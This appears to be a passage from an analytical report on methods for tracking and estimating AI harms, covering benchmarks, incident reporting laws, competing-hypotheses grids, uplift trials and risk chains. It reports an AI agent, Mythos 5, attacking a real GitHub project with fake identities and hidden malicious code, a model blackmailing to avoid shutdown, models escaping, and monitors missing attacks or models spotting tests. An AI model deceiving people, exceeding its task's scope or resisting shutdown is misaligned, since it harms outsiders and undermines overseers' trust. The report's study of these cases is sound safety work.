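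SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful in a more confusing way. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a repair, which automatic tests then check. OpenAI, which had helped create this version of the benchmark, said in February 2026 that the scores had lost their value. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark gives the two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises a model's score without any gain in skill, while the faulty tests lower the scores of models that have the skill. When a new model gained three points, an analyst could not tell whether it was better at programming or had remembered the answer that a faulty test would accept.

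Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with questions that developers cannot see, and tests that change every month. Both kinds stay useful for longer. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors, which matters because someone had to read SWE-bench Verified's tests to discover that they were wrong.

A different problem with the Remote Labor Index is that its scores have risen too suddenly to give much notice. The index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that human evaluators compare the AI's work on each of the 240 projects, worth $144,000 in all, with that of a paid professional. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

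When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of this jump comes from the index's pass-or-fail scoring. Fable 5 designed a ring that was clearly better than earlier models' attempts but still looked unprofessional on close inspection. Because the pass mark is professional quality, a nearly good ring counts the same as a hopeless one. Models can therefore improve on a project for a year without changing the score, then pass with one more small improvement. If they are close to the pass mark on many projects at once, a small improvement makes the score jump. A measure of how far each piece of work fell short would give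 analysts earlier notice.

Such measures are slow to produce because humans still have to do the judging. In a trial for the index, AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model was flawed. An evaluator could find the flaws only by opening the file in the right software.

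A high score on the index also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capability. Perhaps this is because a freelance project comes with a written brief, while an employee has to know a lot that nobody writes down. The difference also matters to analysts of harm, because a criminal who needs the model to work out the plan is asking for something harder than one who has a clear plan and can write a brief.

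### Evidence from use and misuse

Tests show what a model could do, but analysts also need to know what people do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse they find on their services. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Nobody else could have described the attack in such detail, because only Anthropic could read the attackers' requests. But a developer can report only what it detects, and it chooses what to publish. It cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. The number of reports may rise because misuse has increased or because more people are investigating it.

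Incident databases cover many developers. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and a similar monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rely largely on news stories. They are more useful for finding precedents than for measuring trends, because the number of news stories also depends on how interested journalists are. They don't capture frauds whose victims never learned that the voice on the telephone was AI-generated, or near misses inside companies.

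Official figures have some of the same weaknesses. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Attacks could have surged, but the increase could also partly reflect victims who had read about AI attacks and started looking for signs of one. Those signs are often indirect. After an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline that month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that investigations were continuing. It also shows that Burnham was relying on the speed and nature of the attack, although skilled human attackers using ordinary automation can also be fast.

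Even a well-documented incident can enter the record without its most important fact, such as who was responsible. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Anyone who consulted a database during those days would have found an attack by an unknown party.

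Usage data show how widely a capability has spread. Developers publish statistics on what people ask their models to do, usually after software has sorted the conversations by subject. These statistics work well for tracking which occupations adopt AI first, such as programming. They measure criminal use poorly, because it is a small share of all use and criminals disguise their requests.

Some usage data cover the developers' own staff. In November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the use of AI to build AI. According to a summary of the letter by Inc. Russia, a business magazine, Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw AI agents doing the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from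 about half a day's work at the start of the year. Many of these figures are the companies' own estimates, and six days of work by agents may not produce six days of useful research. But an outsider who looked only at products would not have known how fast the practice was growing.

Analysts also scan research papers, either by reading them or by using software to find topics where the number of papers is growing quickly. Papers can reveal a method a year or more before anyone sells a product that uses it. This works best when researchers want to publish. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption standards meant for the coming decades. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency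 review group. They could form the group because Anthropic had published papers on the attack.

A few days later, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced a separate and more sensitive discovery. Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods, which is sensible because a full account would help attackers, but it also means that analysts scanning papers would have missed the discovery.

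### Models that outsiders have not seen

OpenAI provided an unusually clear example of this blind spot on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of an error, Retraction Watch reported. An analyst who had tested every model on the market the day before the release of the manuscripts would still have had no measurement of the model that wrote them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a lower bound on its ability because it might have managed more with further attempts.

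The manuscripts were also a reason to examine cryptography, much of which depends on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve. In October, two months before the companies' statement, an analyst who knew that an unreleased model was solving many hard problems could have asked which of the problems behind cryptography it might solve.

OpenAI has since published one measurement, perplexity, that includes an internal model. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next model. This tells analysts that a stronger model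 exists and gives them a rough idea of how much stronger it is.

Perplexity measures only the results of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the finished model can do. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had about the same perplexity, although later stages of training made GPT-5.2 far more capable. Anyone who relied on perplexity during those years would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

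Employees of AI companies know more than outsiders about what their systems can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control was widening dangerously fast. Outsiders can't easily check such accounts, and people who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a journalist. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed some of the reporting, including a delay in training the company's next model. According to the institute's letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them.

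### What governments are entitled to know

Governments learn about new capabilities partly through agreements to test models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, and the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment. These arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. In late November, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The accord AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary.

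On 16 November, OpenAI went further than testing and signed agreements to let four outside organisations work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

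Two sets of binding rules are now in force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its terms. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and extra duties for developers of the most powerful ones. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply.

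| | California's SB 53 | EU rules and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Extra duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
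| In-house use | Large developers send the state a summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months | Unclear if the developer never puts the model on the EU market |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53, California's AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the incident met the threshold for reporting. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it results in death or injury, and this one caused neither. That limit may be reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it is a poor one for warning. Analysts would like to hear about a model that escapes and does no serious harm, because there is still time to prepare. *OpenAI calls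 for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself wants the law to go further and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

The EU code is broader on this point, since it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days. Only companies that signed the code have committed to those deadlines, though the Act requires the others to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission learns from this notice that a large model is coming, but very little about what it will be able to do.

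SB 53's summaries of in-house use come closest to covering the blind spot. However, developers write the summaries themselves and send them to California's emergency services office, not to the public. The summaries also come only every three months, which is about how long the best open-weight model has recently lagged behind the best closed one. A capability could therefore appear inside a company just after one summary and be close to public release by the next.

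The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting, and Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that California proposed further safety legislation in November. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies, but say California must still ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Britain is preparing to require providers of essential services and their suppliers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Those organizations can describe the damage but may not know which AI model caused it.

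Outsiders still cannot see most test results for models used only inside a company, how hard the testers tried to bring out a dangerous ability, or the near misses that no law requires anyone to report. When OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in internet cryptography, they told the US government, and they say they did so promptly. But they have not published the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public cannot work out how much lead time the government received.

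## How do analysts explain what they see and how harm could follow?

A government with every test result and incident report would still have to work out why the events happened. In May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which AI models could read a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that the man planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind. Some people concluded that AI systems will harm humans to protect themselves. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that researchers can easily steer a model into behaviour that makes headlines. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail and had removed its other options. For example, if the model proposed to email the chief executive, they added a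 line saying he was on a plane.

The same transcript could thus support a warning about AI models or about alarmist researchers. To choose between them, an analyst needs evidence that would differ depending on which warning was right, such as how the model behaves when it reads the same emails but nobody plans to shut it down. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) criticized many such tests for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

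### Listing the rivals

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. The analyst first lists every plausible explanation, preferably with colleagues who disagree, and then lists the evidence, including anything that should have turned up but hasn't. The explanations go across the top of a grid and the evidence goes down the side. The analyst works along each row, asking how likely that piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

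Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation doesn't help an analyst choose among them, however striking it is. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The analyst looks for evidence that separates the explanations, tries to reject each one, and provisionally keeps the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong, and writes down what future events would change it.

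Working along the rows matters because most evidence fits several explanations. An analyst who works down a column, collecting support for one explanation, will usually find plenty.

In the simplest form of the method, analysts judge only whether each item is consistent with an explanation. An item that weakly contradicts an explanation then counts as much against it as one that nearly rules it out. Bayes' rule avoids this problem by using probabilities.

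### A worked example

Suppose reports of skilled cyberattacks on a country's companies double in a year. Criminals may be using AI to do things they couldn't do before. The number of skilled criminals may have grown. Or the number of attacks may be unchanged, and companies may have become more willing to report them. The first explanation calls for a warning about AI, the second for more police, and the third for no warning.

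Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the explanation before considering the evidence, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the explanations. Dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

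All the numbers here are invented. The analyst starts by assigning a probability of 30 per cent to AI assistance, 30 per cent to more attackers and 40 per cent to better reporting. The doubling of reports doesn't change these figures, because it is about equally likely under all three explanations. The analyst then learns that insurers are paying out much more for skilled attacks. Companies claim on their insurance whether or not they tell the government, so the rise in payouts would be surprising if only reporting had changed. Later, investigators find that several gangs long known for crude attacks have begun to carry out skilled ones.

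| | AI assistance | More attackers | Better reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of higher payouts, if this is true | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Probability after the payouts | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Chance of improved gangs, if this is true | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability after both findings | 69% | 23% | 8% |

For the payouts, the analyst multiplies 0.30 by 0.80 to get 0.24 for AI assistance. More attackers also gets 0.24, and better reporting gets 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08. Dividing 0.24 by the total of 0.56 gives AI assistance a probability of 43 per cent. The payouts count heavily against better reporting, but only the improvement in the gangs helps distinguish AI assistance from more attackers.

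A colleague who started out more sceptical, with 10 per cent for AI assistance, 30 per cent for more attackers and 60 per cent for better reporting, would end at 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The two analysts still disagree, but they can now see that they interpret the evidence the same way and differ in their starting estimates.

The arithmetic can mislead in two ways. First, it treats the two findings as independent. If the investigators work for the insurers and found the gangs through the same claims, the analyst has partly counted one finding twice. Second, it assumes the list of explanations is complete. If a talented programmer has started selling ready-made attack tools, crude gangs would improve without AI. An analyst who never thought of this would put too much probability on AI, and the table would not reveal the mistake.

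### Does the method improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies taught the analysis of competing hypotheses for years before anyone tested it properly. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 analysts a problem with a known answer. The analysts had to use facts about a person and four fictional tribes to judge how likely the person was to belong to each tribe. One group had just learned the method and used it, while the other worked however they liked. The trained group was better at telling which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. They were also more coherent, meaning that they came closer to adding up to 100 per cent across the alternatives.

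After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent and then averaged them across analysts. This did help, cutting the average error by 61 per cent.

Later tests of the method were also unfavourable. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined analysts' written reasoning and found that those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared the method with a step-by-step form of Bayes' rule. Neither improved accuracy, but adjusting and averaging people's answers again improved it greatly. An older experiment by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

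It is fair to defend the method by saying that analysts who skip steps haven't really used it, but if professionals skip steps just after their training, they will probably skip more in a busy office. A better defence is that the tribe problem gave people the full list of possibilities, so it could not test whether the method helps analysts think of explanations they would have missed, which is much of its promise. The grid also gives colleagues something specific to criticise. On the present evidence, it makes sense to use the grid to find rival explanations and the evidence that would separate them, but to get the probabilities by asking several analysts separately and averaging their answers.

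### From capability to damage

Analysts also have to explain how a harm that hasn't happened yet could come about. Engineers do something similar for nuclear power stations. They trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and put safety measures at the critical points. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing such paths for AI, both forward from what a system can do to what could follow, and backward from a harm to what would have to happen first.

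For misuse, the path usually runs from a capability through access, intent and execution to damage. In voice-cloning fraud, capability, access and intent are easy to come by, so the difficulty lies in execution. The criminals have to reach a relative, convince her, and get the money out before anybody stops the payment.

The narrowest step is the one that stops the largest share of the attempts that reach it. Suppose that a gang makes 1,000 calls. Relatives answer 400 of them and 200 believe the voice, but the gang collects money from only ten, perhaps because the others call the son back or the bank holds the transfer. A perfect clone would convince all 400 who answer, which would at most double the number of victims, to 20. A new payment service that let the gang collect from half of the 200 convinced relatives would raise it to 100, and an analyst who watched only the quality of cloned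 voices would miss this more dangerous development.

Real counts like these are rare, and even rough probabilities for each step take a lot of work to estimate. Failed attempts are often the best evidence because they show where people got stuck. In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a strong wish to kill, but its attacks with biological agents failed. Execution was evidently the main obstacle to those attacks, though the sect did kill people with nerve gas.

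A narrow step protects people only if attackers can't get around it. If banks hold transfers, the gang can ask for gift cards instead. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system, unlike a valve in a power station, can itself find paths to failure that no diagram includes.

### Measuring uplift

If execution is the bottleneck, the important question is how much uplift a model gives people at that step. Measuring uplift requires a control group, because a novice who succeeds with a model might have done just as well with a search engine.

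*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this kind in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed all the steps in the modelled process.

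The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on a task that 69 per cent of the AI group completed, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success, or more than doubled them.

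So few people finished the workflow that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on finishing it. A determined group with a year and one trained member might also gain more or less from the models than a novice working for a summer. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so the trial can't rule out substantial uplift from current ones.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a different result for novices working on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the two trials suggest that the models of the time gave novices much more knowledge but not much more manual skill. An analyst who accepts this should watch for anything that replaces manual skill, such as better live coaching or laboratory robots. Another rise in scores on written biology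 tests would be less informative, because most people were no longer held back by a lack of knowledge.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI models could break into simulated company networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations on the open internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

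The worst run involved GitHub, a website where programmers share code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then inferred that the target network got software from GitHub and chose a project there without properly checking whether the network had any connection to it. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

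AISI proposed several causes. The model was persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions put the intended solution off limits. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Mythos 5 had also referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise.

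Other explanations focused on the companies and testers. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that industry critics blame many of the year's incidents on the companies' security lapses. Some commentators suspected a marketing stunt or a plot to bring in rules against open-weight models. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes security expert Bruce Schneier dismissing the idea of a conspiracy.

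Poor security and a badly behaved model can both be part of the explanation. Open internet access explains how Mythos 5 could reach a stranger, but not why it tried to deceive one. The faulty instructions might explain the attempt instead, and AISI could check that explanation against its records. In some runs, the model misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the instructions cannot be the whole cause.

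Mythos 5 may still have attacked only because it mistakenly thought the maintainer was simulated, in which case better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted its code. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran Mythos 5 225 times with different numbers of clarifications, while another AI system imitated the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

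Mythos 5 continued the attack equally often no matter how many clarifications it received. With all 16, it did so in every run. When the researchers asked it directly about the situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once it had received about four clarifications. If the attacks were an honest mistake, they should have become rarer as the information improved, so the replays are strong evidence against that explanation.

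The results give more support to the explanation that the model lacked an explicit instruction not to attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three concerning, with good reason, but the order stopped the model in the other 22, which facts about the victim had not done. A tester could therefore state the limits explicitly, while still not relying on the model to obey them.

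The replays also show how Mythos 5 justified its actions. The GitHub project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. In Heuer's grid, it would have the same entry under every hypothesis. The model also used circular reasoning. It claimed that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

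Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Part of that pattern has a simpler explanation. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments were always likely to support the wrong answer, that he was simulated. A fairer test would include cases in which the target was simulated and believing so was inconvenient for the model. Their comparison between models is better evidence of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

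The replays were simulations, and a model that noticed this might have attacked because nobody would suffer. The researchers think this made little difference for Mythos 5. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation.

### Anthropic's reading, and the newer models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October as AISI's study. Anthropic ran its own replays from a chosen point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Associated Press quotes Anthropic's finding that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". XenoSpectrum reports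 that Anthropic judged the case about as serious as an earlier one in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, but somewhat closer to the assigned task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

The two organisations therefore agree that the fault lay partly in the model. Their conclusions are not fully independent, because the organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is due to carry out a separate review.

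It is less clear whether Anthropic would have caught such an attack itself. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own analysis of a similar incident, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed the attack because the model's false reasoning made it look acceptable. The statements concern different incidents, and Anthropic has more than one monitor, so both may be true.

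AISI and Anthropic differ most over why newer models behave better. AISI built 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to solve a task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 per cent of the runs that AISI checked for this, and the newer Claude models mentioned it much more often.

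Models with identical scores can still call for different warnings. Neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. If those stated reasons are accurate, a more capable version of GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attack. Two later OpenAI models fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code 7 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 32 per cent, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the responses it received were fabricated.

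To find out whether the newer Claude models are better behaved or only better at spotting tests, testers need scenarios that the models can't tell from real work. AISI is now trying to make its simulations more realistic.

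## How do analysts estimate the probability of a future harm?

Mythos 5's attack on a GitHub project is evidence that an AI agent may try to harm a stranger without being asked, but analysts can't tell much from it about how many such attacks to expect next year. Estimation, the third of Omand's steps, is meant to produce such numbers. Analysts can count how often similar events have happened, extend a trend, split the harm into stages, or ask experts. Each technique depends on a condition that a new AI capability can easily break.

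### Base rates

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. If criminals locked the files of 40 out of 1,000 hospitals last year, an analyst can start by giving any one hospital a 4 per cent chance of having its files locked next year, then adjust for what makes that hospital unusual. This works as long as the causes of attacks stay much the same. If a new AI model lets amateurs carry out attacks that used to take a skilled gang, 4 per cent is too low, though it is still a better starting point than a guess.

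Analysts often cannot tell which past cases are comparable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015 no country had left the euro, so an analyst judging whether Greece would leave could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions, each of which gives a different rate.

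The choice of which past years to count matters most when the event has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not occurred in n years a probability of 1/(n + 2) of occurring in the next year. Suppose that no cyberattack has ever cut off a whole country's electricity. An analyst who counts from 1988, when the first major internet worm spread, has 38 years without one and gets 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. A colleague who thinks that only the years since ChatGPT's release in 2022 are comparable has four, and gets 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The estimates differ because the analysts disagree about whether AI has made the earlier years irrelevant, and the formula can't determine whether it has.

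### Extending a trend

Extrapolation fails when the cause of the trend changes. Even if the cause stays the same, the forecast depends on which past period the analyst uses. Lyptus Research found that AI models in 2026 could handle hacking tasks about three hours long. If that length keeps doubling every 5.7 months, as it has since 2024, it will reach about 55 hours in two years. If it doubles every 9.8 months, the average pace since 2019, it will reach about 16 hours. To get from either figure to a probability of harm, an analyst also has to estimate what people will do with the models.

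Scientists can sometimes estimate the probability of a large harm by extrapolating from smaller ones. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. The method works because the same physics governs small and large asteroids.

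An analyst could try to estimate the probability of a large AI harm by extrapolating from the number of smaller incidents. This seems reasonable for fraud, since stealing $10 million is a lot like stealing $1 million. But causing a pandemic requires different people, skills and materials than making fraudulent phone calls, so a count of the calls contains almost no information about the probability of a man-made pandemic.

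### A chain of steps

When there are no similar cases to count, an analyst can split the harm into steps that all have to happen and estimate each one, on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that the feared harm is an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a city's water supply within a year. For a capability C, access A, an attempt T and a failure of the defences F, the formula is:

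P(harm) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(T | C, A) × P(F | C, A, T)

The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total | Final result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gains the capability | 0.7 | 70% | 14% |
| Attackers get access to it | 0.6 | 42% | 17% |
| Somebody tries | 0.8 | 34% | 13% |
| The defences fail | 0.3 | 10% | 34% |

The result is about 10 per cent. Learning that the model already exists would raise it only to 14 per cent, while learning that the water company's defences are useless would raise it to 34 per cent. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. For example, if better defences cut the probability of the last step from 0.3 to 0.15, the risk falls to 5 per cent. A government can therefore look for the step that is cheapest to halve.

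The total is also less certain than it looks, because few people could honestly claim that their estimates are accurate to within 0.1. The true figure would be about 4 per cent if every estimate were 0.1 too high, and about 20 per cent if every estimate were 0.1 too low.

### How chains mislead

A common error is to estimate each step as if it were independent of the others. Suppose that the analyst doesn't know whether the country is careless or careful about security and thinks each equally likely. In a careless country, attackers get access with probability 0.9 and the defences fail with probability 0.5. In a careful one, the figures are 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, as in the table. But attackers who have got access are probably in a careless country, where the defences are also weak. The right figure for the last step is therefore 0.4, and the total rises from 10 to 13 per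 cent. Treating the steps as independent can also make the estimate too high. If attackers get the model because its weights are public, the water company can use it too, and may repair its systems before they attack.

Leaving out other routes to the same harm usually causes a larger error. For example, an employee might be able to shut down the water supply with help from an ordinary chatbot, without the new capability. If that route also has a 10 per cent chance and is independent of the first, the total probability is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01, or 19 per cent, nearly double. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls the inability to list the possible catastrophes the central limitation of current AI risk analysis. Splitting one route into more steps makes the underestimate worse, because ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a total of only 11 per cent. A long chain can make almost anything look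 unlikely, while the added detail makes the analysis seem more thorough.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he warns that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps leading to it are very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and an analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. The average risk is about 6 per cent, yet in 11 of the 16 possible combinations the risk is below 1 per cent, and in one it is 66 per cent. The average is still the right number to use for a decision that can't wait. If there is time for research, the spread is a strong reason to find out which combination is true.

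### Chains for real cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this sort. One covers ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, used against small and medium-sized companies. Each model estimates a year's damage:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

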